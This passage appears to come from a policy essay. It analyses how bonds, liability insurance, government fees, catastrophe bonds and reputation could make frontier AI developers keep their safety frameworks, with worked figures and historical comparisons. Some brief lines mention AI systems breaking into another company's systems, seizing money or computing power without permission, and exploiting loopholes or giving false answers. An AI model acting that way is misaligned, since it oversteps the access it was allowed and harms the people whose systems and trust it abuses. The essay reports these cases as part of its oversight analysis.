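Naming several claimants makes it more likely that someone will pursue a genuine breach. If each of three independent claimants has a 50% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one does is 87.5%. It also makes false claims more likely. If each claimant has a 5% chance of bringing one, the chance of at least one is about 14%. The contract could discourage false claims by making claimants pay the developer's costs if the panel finds a claim baseless. It should also state that a settlement with one claimant does not bind the others. Otherwise the developer could settle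 with a friendly claimant to block the rest, as Laidlaw tried to do.

A modest reward makes the claimant easy to buy off. If a claimant hopes for $40 million and the developer expects to lose $10 billion, the developer could offer ten times the reward for silence. To reduce this risk, Cooter and Porat suggest choosing a collector with a reputation to protect, such as a consumer organisation. Schelling's remedy of betting with many people may work better. If 1,000 employees knew about the breach and each demanded $10 million to keep quiet, the developer would have to pay them as much as it hoped to save. The contract could also double the forfeit if the developer paid anyone not to claim.

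A ban on settlement would go further, but the parties to a contract can usually agree to change it, so they could remove the ban. To prevent that, the ban needs to be backed by law or enforced by a trustee who must collect the full sum and cannot accept less. A ban would also stop an honest developer from settling a weak claim for a small sum, and would force the trustee to collect the full sum for a trivial breach. To limit these problems, the contract could set small forfeits for small breaches in advance and allow settlements only if the panel approved them and published its reasons. If paying the full amount at once would bankrupt the developer, the panel could let it pay in instalments or in shares without reducing the total.

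## Can insurers enforce a developer's safety policy?

Whoever is entitled to a developer's bond may be reluctant to claim it. An insurer has more reason to look for a breach, because it may not have to pay if the developer broke the terms of its insurance policy. It can also charge a careless developer more or stop covering it. Some scholars therefore hope that insurers could act as private regulators of AI developers.

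### From application to renewal

An insurer's influence begins before it sells a policy. Before setting a premium, it asks applicants about their precautions, and for large risks it may send engineers to inspect. An insurer that covers a $1 billion loss expects to pay $20 million a year if the annual chance of that loss is 2%, and $10 million if it is 1%. A precaution that cuts the risk from 2% to 1% could therefore save the customer about $10 million a year, provided the insurer can see that the precaution is in place.

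Most policies also contain coverage conditions, and the insurer can refuse to pay a claim if the customer broke one. It can also cancel the policy if the customer lied to get it. In 2022 Travelers asked a federal court to cancel a cyber policy it had sold to International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer. The company had stated that its staff needed more than a password to log in. After a ransomware attack, Travelers found that the extra login step protected only the firewall, and the company agreed to give up the policy.

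Exclusions remove whole categories of loss, however careful the customer was. Policies commonly exclude wars and nuclear accidents, for example.

Most business policies last a year, and at renewal the insurer can raise the price, add conditions or decline to renew without proving that anyone broke a promise. In Insurance Times, Tracey-Lee Kus of the broker Aon describes cyber insurers as working from past claims and 12-month policies. But a frontier developer may release several models between renewals.

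### Writing the safety framework into the policy

An insurer could require a developer to follow its own safety framework with a condition like this:

> The Insured will follow the safety framework attached to this policy. It will give the Insurer 60 days' written notice before removing or weakening any test, safeguard or promise to delay a model. The Insurer may accept the change, raise the premium, or exclude models released after the change. If the Insured makes such a change without notice, this policy does not cover losses caused by models released after it.

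Anthropic can currently publish a change to its safety policy on the day it takes effect, but this clause would require it to tell its insurer two months earlier. With a bond that punishes only breaches, the difficulty is showing that a revision broke a promise. The insurer would not have to show that. It could charge more for a change that added risk and accept without objection one that replaced a weak test with a better one.

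But the insurer would judge each change by what it might have to pay, and every policy has a limit. If the limit is $300 million, halving a 2% chance of catastrophe saves the insurer an expected $3 million, whether the catastrophe would cost the public $1 billion or $10 trillion. An insurer might therefore care more about copyright lawsuits than about a promise to pause.

The law also restricts these conditions. Since 2016, English law has generally barred insurers from refusing a claim over a breach that could not have made the loss more likely, and many American states have similar rules. A developer that published a report three days late would probably still be covered.

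A refused claim can also leave victims unpaid. British law deals with this for cars by making insurers pay the people a driver injures even if the driver broke the policy's terms. The insurer can then seek repayment from the driver. The same rule would work well for an AI developer rich enough to repay its insurer, since the victims would get their money and the developer would still bear the loss.

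### Boilers, reactors and fuel tanks

Steam boilers are the classic example of insurers succeeding as regulators. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company opened in Connecticut in 1866, a year after a boiler explosion destroyed the steamboat *Sultana* and killed more than 1,000 people. The company inspected the boilers it covered, and many American states still let insurers' inspectors carry out legally required checks. Explosions became rare in the twentieth century, but by then engineers had also agreed on common design rules and states had begun to enforce them. An AI developer might also gain billions by skipping a delay that its safety policy requires, far more than a boiler's owner gains by skipping an inspection.

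Nuclear power is a closer match, because private insurers would not cover the worst accidents. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the government capped reactor operators' liability and promised up to $500 million on top of the $60 million that private insurers offered. Today operators must buy $500 million of private cover for each site. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the large reactors share the excess, up to about $166 million per reactor. Together these cover about $16 billion, and Congress would have to decide who pays for the rest.

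The private cover comes from American Nuclear Insurers, which employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants regularly and adjusts premiums according to what the inspectors find (Trout 2025, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*). Each owner also has a stake in its competitors' safety, since it may have to help pay for their accidents. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the owners founded an institute to inspect one another's plants, and a mutual insurer controlled by the owners uses the institute's ratings to set premiums. The political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 book about this system *Hostages of Each Other*. But federal inspectors also work at every plant, so it is hard to say how much the insurers and owners achieved by themselves.

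The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio has called for compulsory liability insurance for AI companies, like that required of nuclear plant operators. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) argues that the nuclear scheme would need heavy changes to work for AI. The United States has roughly a hundred reactors, all in known places, and an accident at one is a single local event. One faulty AI model could cause losses at thousands of businesses at once. The comparison works better for a disaster that starts inside a developer, such as the theft of a dangerous model, because there are even fewer frontier developers than reactor owners.

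The best statistical evidence comes from underground fuel tanks. In *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (2011), the economists Haitao Yin, Howard Kunreuther and Matthew White studied a state that closed its public fund for cleaning up leaks, which forced tank owners to buy private insurance. The insurers charged more for riskier tanks, and costly leaks fell by more than 20%. Because the study compared private insurance with the public fund, it shows the value of pricing by risk, but it doesn't show that insured owners are more careful than uninsured ones.

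### Why insurers often fail as regulators

*Outsourcing Regulation* (2012), by the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue, makes the case for insurers. As Trout summarises it, an insurer that has sold a policy profits from every accident it prevents, and it can attract customers by charging less when risks fall. American car insurers developed crash tests long before the federal road safety agency did, and they lobbied for compulsory airbags.

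Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz's *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022) gives examples of insurers that underpriced coverage to win customers, failed to agree on standards, or settled for superficial compliance. A liability insurer can also save money by helping its customer avoid blame, which doesn't help the people who get hurt.

Cyber insurance supports the sceptics. Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff studied it in 2025 for lessons about AI and concluded, according to Allen, that insurers competed on price and breadth of cover instead of demanding better security. Insurers may also have helped to finance the attackers by routinely reimbursing ransoms. LawAI, a research institute, adds that most organisations kept attacks secret for fear of lawsuits and bad publicity, so insurers lacked the data to price the risk.

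Schwarcz and Wolff also found that insurers hired lawyers who hid damning information about their customers' security failures. If an AI insurer did the same, it would lower p, the chance that a broken safety promise leads to a penalty, because fewer outsiders would learn that the promise had been broken.

Trout finds that insurers do best when they specialise, when their customers own them, and when a few large customers face rare but enormous losses. Even Abraham and Schwarcz accept that specialised insurers can be effective. Frontier AI has few customers and potentially enormous losses, but other conditions are poor. The law on AI harms is unsettled, criminals may cause much of the damage, and there is little history of claims. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance but did not fund this research.

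### The AI insurance market in 2026

Most insurers are trying to avoid covering AI. More than 60 asked American state regulators in 2026 for permission to exclude it from future policies, by Allen's count, and regulators have approved over 80% of such requests. Many want to use standard wording from a subsidiary of the data company Verisk. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes three versions. The broadest excludes injuries, property damage and harms such as defamation from a general liability policy if they arise from generative AI. The narrower versions exclude only some of these.

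The insurer W.R. Berkley proposed to exclude claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Other insurers may never apply their exclusions. AIG, for instance, has said it has no current plans to do so. The exclusions mainly affect businesses that use AI, but they also show how insurers can give up their influence, since an insurer that would pay nothing after an AI accident has no reason to inspect anyone's safeguards.

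Insurers are now considering AI agents as well. In July 2026 Verisk's subsidiary confirmed that it was drafting exclusions for them. Eleven days later, OpenAI acknowledged that models it was testing had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

A few specialists do sell AI cover, some of it with conditions. The insurer Munich Re evaluated an AI tool for screening mortgages before insuring its performance, and underwriters at Beazley ask customers how they govern their use of AI. The amounts remain small beside the sums at stake for a leading developer:

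| Cover, cost or cash | Amount |
|---|---|
| Armilla AI's maximum per customer | $25 million |
| AIUC's maximum per customer | $50 million |
| OpenAI's reported cover for new AI risks | $300 million |
| Anthropic's copyright settlement with authors | $1.5 billion |
| Most that insurers could provide to one company, by Trout's estimate | $20 billion |
| Anthropic's cash before it sold shares to the public | $131 billion |

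The news site Semafor reported in October 2025 that Anthropic had to pay part of that settlement from its own funds. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, confirmed from the prospectus that insurance had not covered the full amount. According to EconoFact, some AI companies have considered setting aside investors' money for future claims. OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly looked at creating a captive, an insurance company that a business owns to insure itself. A captive is unlikely to enforce a safety framework against the company that owns it.

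Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that its current insurance policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for a catastrophic AI-related incident (Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). It adds that a single insurer, or even the whole industry, may lack the capacity or expertise to cover one (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*). The figures in the table support this warning, even though companies list many remote dangers in a prospectus to protect themselves from lawsuits.

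The shortage may ease. Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in May 2026 that existing policies pay some AI claims and that a specialised market will develop, as it did for cyber risks. The cyber market took about twenty years to mature, however, and AI insurers also have difficulty judging the most capable models. The broker Gallagher Re found that restricted access to some models leaves insurers to "price uncertainty rather than risk". The evaluators now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI could help if the developers let insurers read the evaluators' full findings.

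### Would a rich developer miss its cover?

The trillion-dollar developer from earlier sections stands to gain $10 billion by skipping a six-week delay. Suppose that skipping it raises the chance of a catastrophe this year from 1% to 2%, and that a catastrophe would use up all the developer's insurance cover. With $20 billion of cover, a premium that matched the risk would rise by $200 million. If the insurer instead kept the premium and refused to pay any claim, the developer would lose $400 million on average. With $300 million of cover, these figures would be $3 million and $6 million.

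None of these sums would deter the developer, even though an insurer facing a $20 billion claim would search hard for a breach. The developer could also cancel the policy and keep the premium. Insurers charge more than they expect to pay out, so a company that can absorb the loss may save money by going without insurance. Trout similarly suspects that Sam Altman and Elon Musk wouldn't behave much differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion in cash for accidents.

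An insurer's conditions have much more force when a developer needs insurance to do business. If a developer could not legally release a model without cover, an insurer could block the release, and the $10 billion gain, by refusing to cover the model. Reactor operators, for example, must have insurance to keep their licences.

Customers and lenders can also require insurance, but they mostly care about risks other than an AI catastrophe. Trout notes that developers practically need general liability and cyber policies to sell to large businesses. These policies rarely cover an AI catastrophe. Allen reports that customers also have little bargaining power because so few companies sell frontier models. S&P Global reports that the lenders and investors behind data centres set their own insurance requirements. A lender that wants a building insured against fire has no obvious reason to check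 whether the tenant ran its biological safety tests.

Company directors may have a stronger personal reason to want insurance, because shareholders can sue them individually. According to Sellers, Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that this cover was becoming more expensive. An insurer could tie this cover to the safety framework, but Tom Baker and Sean Griffith found in *The Missing Monitor in Corporate Governance* (2006) that directors' insurers often did little to prevent misconduct.

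Trout proposes that the government require the few largest developers to insure against catastrophes, preferably through one specialised insurer that they jointly own. He would not let a developer satisfy the rule with an insurer that it alone owns. Joint ownership would give each developer a reason to object when another weakened its safeguards, as it does for owners of nuclear reactors. But the developers might also agree to be lenient with one another, or use the inspections to learn each other's secrets.

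### When insurance makes a developer less careful

Insurance can also weaken a developer's reason to be careful, because someone else will pay for part of the damage, a problem economists call moral hazard. Suppose a safeguard costs $150 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $20 billion loss from 2% to 1%. This reduces expected losses by $200 million a year, so a developer that bears the whole loss gains by paying for the safeguard. If insurance covers half the loss and the premium doesn't depend on the safeguard, the developer's expected saving falls to $100 million, which is less than the safeguard costs.

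| Developer's insurance | Yearly saving from the safeguard | Does the developer install it? |
|---|---|---|
| None | $200 million | Yes |
| Full cover at a fixed premium | Nothing | No |
| Fixed premium, but the developer pays the first $5 billion | $50 million | No |
| Full cover at a premium that matches the risk | $200 million | Yes |

The insurer can restore the incentive by pricing the safeguard correctly or by making it a condition of cover. Either way, the insurer must know whether the developer has installed the safeguard and whether it works. If the insurer can't tell, the safeguard is worth its cost to the developer only if the developer bears at least the first $15 billion of the loss.

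This moral hazard is currently small for the largest developers. A company with $300 million of cover would bear 98.5% of a $20 billion loss itself. The hazard would grow if governments helped insurers offer much more cover, as Allen recommends for catastrophic AI losses.

The bond contract should prohibit the developer from insuring its own bond. If a developer posted $20 billion against a promise to pause and an insurer agreed to reimburse any forfeited money, the insurer would bear most of the cost of a breach.

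### A government fee for each training run

Trout's 2024 proposal would bypass private insurers by having the government charge developers a compulsory fee for each large training run. In return, the government would insure them against disasters too large for the private market. A government agency would estimate the harm from various disasters, and experts, including the developers' own, would estimate how likely each one was. If a model had one chance in 1,000 of causing $10 trillion of damage, the fee would be $10 billion.

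If a developer weakened its safety framework and the experts doubled their estimate of the danger, the fee for its next training run would rise by $10 billion, as much as the developer could gain by skipping the six-week delay. The increase would apply without anyone having to prove a breach or collect a forfeit.

The scheme depends on honest estimates, and a developer would prefer low ones. Trout would use the Bayesian Truth Serum, in which each expert answers a question and also predicts how the others will answer it. The method rewards answers that are more common than the experts predicted. If the experts expected 10% of the group to choose an answer and 20% do, each expert who chose it scores the natural logarithm of 20/10, or about 0.69. If only 5% do, each scores about −0.69. In theory, experts do best by answering honestly as long as they expect most of the others to do so.

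Trout would therefore have independent experts make up the vast majority of respondents, and he might ignore a developer's own answers when setting its fee. He would fine developers that colluded and reward people who exposed the collusion. A developer might still exaggerate the danger of a rival's model to raise the rival's costs. It would also be difficult to find enough experts who know the unreleased models but have no ties to the industry.

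Trout recommends spending the fees on public programmes such as safety research. Developers would contribute to the projects they liked, and the government would add more when several developers supported the same one. Under the usual formula, a project that received four contributions of $1 million would end up with $16 million, while a single contribution of $4 million would attract no extra money. Developers could exploit this by agreeing to back each other's projects.

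Even honest experts would be estimating the chance of something that has never happened. If their estimates ranged from one in 10,000 to one in 100, the fee for a $10 trillion disaster could be anywhere from $1 billion to $100 billion. The harm is hard to estimate too. AI Frontiers' *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* proposes that the US government ask insurers to estimate the losses from imagined AI catastrophes, as it already does for terrorist attacks. That could improve the estimates of damage, but it would not settle how likely the catastrophes are.

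The fee must also depend on how carefully each developer behaves. Trout criticises the government's old fees for insuring nuclear plants because they depended only on a plant's maximum power, so an operator could not lower them by running its plant more safely. He recommends basing the AI fee on the computing used in training, adjusted for improvements in methods. Unless the survey also covered each developer's safeguards, a careful company and a reckless one would pay the same for models of the same size.

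Timing is another weakness. Trout suggests repeating the survey about once a year and keeping the fee scale fixed between surveys. A developer that had already paid for a training run could break a promise about releasing the model and pay nothing more until its next run. The fee for extinction risk would really be a tax, because no government could insure against extinction.

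## Do AI catastrophe bonds put the developer's own money at risk?

Private insurers can offer AI developers only limited cover, and two proposals published in 2026 would use catastrophe bonds, sold to investors, to provide more. The investors lose their money if a defined disaster occurs, so a developer that caused one would be better off for having sold the bond. The name is misleading here because it suggests the kind of bond a coal company posts, where the company loses its own money if it abandons the mine.

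| | Posted safety bond | AI catastrophe bond |
|---|---|---|
| Who puts up the money | The developer | Investors |
| What releases it | A broken promise | A disaster |
| Who loses it | The developer | Investors |
| Who receives it | The named beneficiary | The developer or the people it harmed |
| What the developer pays if nothing happens | The cost of tying up its money | A yearly coupon |

### How investors came to insure hurricanes

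Insurers turned to financial markets in the 1990s, after Hurricane Andrew and the Northridge earthquake in California had left them short of capital. Pain (2024), in *Catalysing Cyber Risk Transfer to Capital Markets*, describes how a catastrophe bond usually works. Suppose an insurer wants $100 million of cover against a Florida hurricane for three years. It sets up a special-purpose company, which sells $100 million of bonds and keeps the proceeds in safe investments as collateral. The insurer pays a yearly coupon of, say, 6%, which works like an insurance premium and goes to the investors along with the interest on the collateral. If a hurricane meets the conditions in the contract, some or all of the $100 million goes to the insurer. The investors get back whatever remains after three years.

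Investors put up the collateral at the start, so the insurer doesn't have to worry that they will fail to pay. The investors like the high return, and hurricanes have little effect on their other investments. They held $65.6 billion of catastrophe bonds at the end of June 2026, according to Artemis' *Q2 2026 Catastrophe Bond & ILS Market Report* (2026).

Nearly all catastrophe bonds cover natural disasters. Of the risks they cover, cyberattacks are the most similar to AI risk, and full-format cyber bonds totaled only $1.235 billion at the end of 2025. No AI developer is known to have sold a catastrophe bond. GovAI's *Underwriting the Agent Economy* lists the bonds among several possible ways to cover the most extreme AI risks, along with an insurer owned by the developers and government support.

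### The AI Frontiers proposal

AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026), published in January, proposes that developers sell catastrophe bonds through a special-purpose company. Its formula for the coupon starts with the share of their money that investors should expect to lose in an average year, then adds a multiple of that figure to reward them for the risk:

coupon = expected loss + (risk multiple × expected loss)

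With an expected loss of 2% and a risk multiple of 4, the coupon is 2% + (4 × 2%), or 10%. With a multiple of 6, it is 14%. The proposal assumes five developers (Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI) would each pay about $10 million a year. Their combined $50 million would pay a 14% coupon on about $350 million of collateral, or a 10% coupon on $500 million. The proposal treats this as a starting point and suggests the market could reach $3 billion to $5 billion within years.

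The 2% expected loss is a guess, because there is no record of AI catastrophes to calculate it from. The multiple is easier to check. It is normally the whole coupon divided by the expected loss, which is 5 to 7 for this proposal. Property bonds averaged 2.97 in 2025, according to figures from the rating agency AM Best reported in Artemis' *Novelty premium in cyber cat bonds has reduced*. The insurer Beazley paid multiples of 10.5 to 11.3 on two sets of cyber bonds in 2024, and 5.1 to 8.5 on its latest ones. The proposal's range is therefore plausible for a company that investors already know. If they demanded a multiple of 11 from a newcomer, the coupon would be 22%, and $50 million a year would support only about $227 million of collateral.

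Even at the lower price, the developers would pay $50 million a year for payouts that average $7 million to $10 million. Anthropic has enough cash to set aside $500 million by itself and pay no coupon. AI Frontiers suggests that regulators could make the bonds a condition of a licence. Without such a rule, the richest developers seem to have little reason to buy much of this cover.

Another reason for investors to charge a lot is that an AI disaster would probably also lower the price of AI companies' shares, which many investors own. The proposed remedy is for them to bet against technology shares at the same time.

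### A safety score that changes the price

Each developer's coupon would be a base rate plus a surcharge that depends on its score in a "Catastrophic Risk Index". Independent assessors would compile the index from evaluations of dangerous capabilities, safety practices and controls, drawing on the work of groups such as METR and Apollo Research. If a developer weakened its safeguards, its score would worsen and its coupon would rise.

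A bond's coupon usually follows a formula fixed at the time of sale. Without the floating surcharge, a developer could sell a three-year bond, weaken its safety framework the next day and pay nothing extra until it sold another. The bond's market price might fall, but investors would bear that loss.

The index would work only if assessors could see what developers are doing and were free to publish a score. AI Frontiers expects developers to disclose risk metrics and accept outside audits to attract investors. But developers may resist disclosing the most useful facts, as Anthropic did when it redacted much of METR's evidence about its research. AI Frontiers reports that Daniel Reti, an author of the proposal, runs a startup that measures AI risk, which gives him a commercial interest in this market.

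### Can investors price a danger that developers can't predict?

*AI Risk Bonds* (Papyshev, Chan and Migliorini, 2026) proposes a similar security for the failures of present-day AI, such as a model that exploits a loophole in its instructions or persistently gives false answers where accuracy matters. Each developer would write its own trigger. Investors would assess the trigger and the developer with help from accredited auditors, and demand a higher return if they disliked either.

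In their model, an AI system has an uncertain impact on the world, which can be good (a positive number) or bad (a negative one). Investors lose everything if the impact is as bad as a threshold τ, or worse. If μ is the average impact that investors expect and s measures how uncertain they are, the chance of losing their money is

1 / (1 + e^((μ − τ)/s))

The table applies this formula to invented numbers, with a safe investment that pays 4% and investors who care only about their average return. Papyshev and his co-authors assume that investors also dislike risk, which would raise the required returns.

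| Case | μ | s | τ | Chance of loss | Return investors need |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investors know little about the system | 10 | 10 | −10 | 11.9% | 18.1% |
| The developer discloses more | 10 | 5 | −10 | 1.8% | 5.9% |
| The developer also narrows the trigger | 10 | 5 | −20 | 0.2% | 4.3% |

Disclosure cuts the return sharply between the first case and the second, which is the model's most attractive result. But the developer gets another reduction in the third case by choosing a more extreme trigger, although its system is no safer. Papyshev and his co-authors expect investors to penalise a trigger that is too narrow. Their formula implies the opposite, because a narrow trigger almost never costs investors money. Investors would penalise a vague trigger, since they couldn't tell when they might lose money.

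Letting each developer write its own trigger also makes the returns hard to compare. A low return could mean that the developer is careful or that its bond covers very little. A standard trigger would solve this, but Papyshev and his co-authors reject a fixed list because it would soon be out of date.

Nor can anyone measure μ or s. The article accepts that neither outsiders nor auditors can estimate the true risks in advance. Auditors would instead certify that a developer manages its risks well. That may help investors rank developers, but they still wouldn't know whether the chance of a payout is 2% or 12%.

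The cyber market gives some grounds for optimism. When Beazley sold its first cyber bond in 2023, one market participant complained that the risk analysis was "a little bit too loose", according to Insurance Insider ILS's *First cyber bond illuminates ILS challenges but next steps in motion*. For a later bond, Beazley let two modelling firms study its detailed underwriting data and gave investors both sets of results. AM Best thinks this openness may partly explain why Beazley now pays investors less. But Beazley was selling the risk of a large portfolio of existing policies, whereas a frontier developer would be asking investors to judge a few models, some of them not yet built.

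### Courts, measurements and industry totals

The trigger also determines how soon victims get paid and whether a careless developer pays more than a careful one. AI Frontiers discusses three kinds:

| Trigger | Example for AI | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court decision | A court orders the developer to pay more than $1 billion in damages | Ties the payout to proven responsibility | Can take years |
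| Measured event | A model gains control of more than a set amount of money or computing power without permission | Fast | The measurement may miss a real disaster or count a harmless event |
| Industry-wide loss | AI causes more than $10 billion of insured losses in a year | Nobody has to prove whose model was responsible | A careful developer's bond pays out for a careless rival's accident |

Investors are used to catastrophe bonds triggered by the insurer's actual losses. These made up 81% of the value sold in the second quarter of 2026, compared with 15% for bonds triggered by industry-wide losses and just over 3% for those triggered by measurements of the event itself. A court-based trigger would be closest to one based on the insurer's losses, because a developer's losses from a catastrophe would mostly be legal damages.

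Some cyber bonds already tie investors' losses to the length of an outage or to the insurance industry's total losses. In 2024 the reinsurer Hannover Re sold a small bond whose payout depended on how long major American cloud computing regions stayed offline. Artemis reports that investors in one of Swiss Re's bonds start to lose money when a cyber event costs the insurance industry $9 billion, and lose everything at $11.5 billion. If the losses rise in proportion between those points, a $10 billion event would cost investors 40% of their money.

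An outage is easier to measure than an AI system's misbehaviour. For example, a reader of AI Frontiers asked how a contract would treat money that an AI system controlled through an account in a person's name.

AI Frontiers suggests combining triggers, so that a measured event would move the money into escrow and a court would later decide whether to release it. This would secure the money quickly, but victims would still have to wait for the court.

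### The World Bank's pandemic bonds

The World Bank's pandemic bonds show how hard it is to write a trigger based on measurements. After the 2014 Ebola crisis in West Africa, the Bank wanted money to reach poor countries soon after a dangerous outbreak began. In 2017 it sold $320 million of the bonds and arranged another $105 million of cover through similar contracts called swaps. Donor governments paid the premiums.

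The World Bank's pandemic bonds came in two classes. The safer one paid 6.5% above a benchmark interest rate and the riskier one 11.1% (World Bank, 2017). Artemis' *IBRD CAR 111-112* gives expected losses of 3.57% and 7.74%, so both premiums were less than twice the modelled loss, though Insurance Journal's *Why World Bank's Controversial Pandemic Bonds Didn't Function as Hoped* (2020) calls them "juicy". Investors accepted moderate premiums for a new kind of risk because they had a model and exact conditions to rely on.

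Those conditions soon prevented a payout. By December 2018 an Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of Congo had killed enough people for a 30% payout on the riskier bonds, but it had not spread enough across borders. It reached Uganda the following June, when there were almost 1,400 confirmed deaths, but it never met all the conditions, so a separate cash fund had to help instead.

For a coronavirus, the World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020) lists the main requirements:

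- at least 250 cases, and 250 deaths in the countries that counted towards the trigger
- at least 20 deaths in each of two or more countries
- laboratory confirmation of more than 20% of cases
- at least 12 weeks since the start of the outbreak
- exponential growth in cases across the countries that counted

The Center for Global Development points out that a brochure had promised payment "within days of an outbreak", although nobody could collect before the twelfth week. In early April 2020, the firm that did the calculations found that cases were not growing fast enough to trigger a payout. Artemis suggests this may have been because cases were declining in China, one of the countries in the formula. When the firm recalculated a week later, it found that growth had met the test on 31 March, and the bonds and swaps paid out $195.84 million.

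In the World Bank's defence, the world's poorest countries had only 0.62% of reported cases when the outbreak met the final condition, so the money arrived fairly early in their own epidemics. The payout was also nearly twice the $107.2 million that donors had paid in premiums. But in *The devil's in the detail*, Tacheva, Brown and colleagues (2025) reviewed this scheme and three other ways of financing responses to disease, and concluded that design flaws had kept them from delivering what they promised. The World Bank did not renew the cover.

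Each condition had a purpose, such as keeping investors from paying for a small local outbreak, but together they delayed one payout and prevented another. An AI developer would also be tempted to add conditions, because each one makes a payout less likely and lowers the coupon.

### What weakening a policy would cost

Suppose the trillion-dollar developer has sold $100 million of catastrophe bonds, a fifth of the $500 million in the AI Frontiers proposal, and pays a 10% coupon, or $10 million a year. It then drops its promise to delay a model by six weeks, which gains it $10 billion. Its safety score worsens enough to double investors' expected loss from 2% to 4%. If the coupon stays at five times the expected loss, it doubles to 20%.

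The developer now pays an extra $10 million a year, but its net cost is only about $8 million because the bond's expected payout has also risen by $2 million. The $20 billion forfeit calculated earlier for this promise has an even chance of being enforced, so its expected cost is $10 billion, which is 1,000 times the extra annual coupon.

| Bonds the developer has sold | Extra coupon in one year | Extra coupon over three years |
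|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $10 million | $30 million |
| $500 million | $50 million | $150 million |
| $5 billion | $500 million | $1.5 billion |
| $20 billion | $2 billion | $6 billion |
| $100 billion | $10 billion | $30 billion |

The developer would need to have sold $100 billion of bonds, more than the whole catastrophe bond market, for their cost to match the $10 billion gain within a year. AI Frontiers expects all developers together to sell at most $5 billion in the coming years, and even the three-year cost of that amount would be less than a sixth of the gain.

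The surcharge has an advantage over a forfeit because it could rise without anyone having to prove a breach, as an insurer's premium can. It could therefore influence relatively small spending decisions, such as whether to pay $5 million for an extra safety test that would improve the developer's score.

A regulator could put more of the developer's own money at risk by requiring it to buy part of its own bond and take losses before other investors. If the developer supplied the first $20 billion of collateral, it would lose all of that before outside investors lost anything. But this would work like an escrow account that is forfeited only if harm occurs, so a developer that broke its promise and happened to cause no harm would still lose nothing. Neither proposal requires this.

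### Money for victims and a public price

Catastrophe bonds are better suited to compensating victims. If an accident bankrupted the developer, the collateral would still be available, and the contract could require that it go directly to the victims. $500 million could make a large difference after a local disaster, but it would cover only 0.005% of the damage from a $10 trillion catastrophe.

The bonds would also give the public a rough market price for AI risk. A 10% coupon implies an expected loss of about 3.4% at the multiple for property bonds, but only 0.9% at the multiple of 11 that Beazley paid in 2024. The price would also leave out the worst outcomes, because investors' losses are capped, as insurers' are. Investors have no financial reason to charge for the risk of human extinction, since nobody would be left to collect the principal.

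AI Frontiers argues that a failure to sell the bonds would be a warning that the risk was higher than developers or regulators had assumed. But the bonds might also fail to sell because investors disliked the trigger or because developers could get cheaper cover elsewhere. *ILS will return to the cyber conversation in time* (Evans, 2026) attributes the lack of new full-format cyber bonds in the first eight months of 2026 to conditions in the wider insurance market.

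Changes in the price of an existing bond would be more informative. In late February 2020, buyers were offering about 45 to 55 cents on the dollar for the riskier pandemic bonds. By 2 March some offers had fallen to 5 cents, more than six weeks before the official calculation confirmed a payout. If one AI developer's bonds fell similarly while its rivals' held steady, customers, staff and regulators would learn that investors had become worried about that company.

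## Can a company's reputation serve as its bond?

A falling bond price can be a warning about an AI developer, but the developer loses nothing else unless customers, staff or investors act on the warning. Reputation works through their reaction. Economists have identified when the threat of losing customers is enough to make a company keep its word.

### Paying extra for honesty

*The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (Klein and Leffler, 1981) studied products whose quality buyers can't judge until they have paid. Klein and Leffler assumed that no court would enforce a promise and that managers cared only about money. To make reputation as powerful as possible, they also assumed that if a company cheated one customer, every customer would know by the next purchase and none would trust it again.

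Even then, a company may cheat. Under strong competition, the price barely covers the cost of making a good product, so an honest company earns nothing extra and loses little if its customers leave. It could make more money by selling one batch of shoddy goods at the full price. To prevent this, customers have to pay more than a good product costs to make. Klein and Leffler call the extra payment a kind of "protection money", which the company keeps receiving only while it stays honest.

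If the premium brings in a profit of π every year, r is the yearly interest rate and G is the one-time gain from cheating, a company keeps its word when

π / r > G

The left side is the present value of all future premiums, which is the company's reputational loss, R, if every customer stops paying them. Suppose customers of the trillion-dollar developer from earlier sections pay it an extra $1.2 billion a year because they trust its safety promises. At a 10% interest rate, those payments are worth $12 billion today. That is more than the $10 billion the developer would gain by skipping its six-week delay, so it keeps its promise without posting a bond. The premium is only 2.4% of its $50 billion in revenue.

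The answer depends heavily on what the developer expects to happen to the premium:

| What the developer expects | Value today of the premiums it would lose | Does it keep a promise that costs $10 billion? |
|---|---|---|
| $1.2 billion a year for ever | $12 billion | Yes |
| The premium doubles each year until the fourth year, then stays level | $79 billion | Yes |
| The same growth, but only current customers learn of the breach | $12 billion | Yes |
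| The premium ends after three years | $3 billion | No |
| Each year there is a 30% chance that the premium ends for good | $2.1 billion | No |

Klein and Leffler point out that a growing company has more future sales to lose, so a smaller price premium is enough to keep it honest. But they also note that cheating is more profitable when a company has new customers who know nothing of its past. A fast-growing AI developer has both more future sales to lose and more of these new customers, and its gain from breaking a promise may be growing too.

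A short horizon is more damaging. If everyone knows which year will be a company's last, the company will cheat that year because it has no later sales to lose. Customers foresee this and refuse to pay a premium that year, so the company has nothing to lose by cheating the year before either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year. Uncertainty about the final date can prevent this, but if the end is likely to come soon, the future premiums are still worth little.

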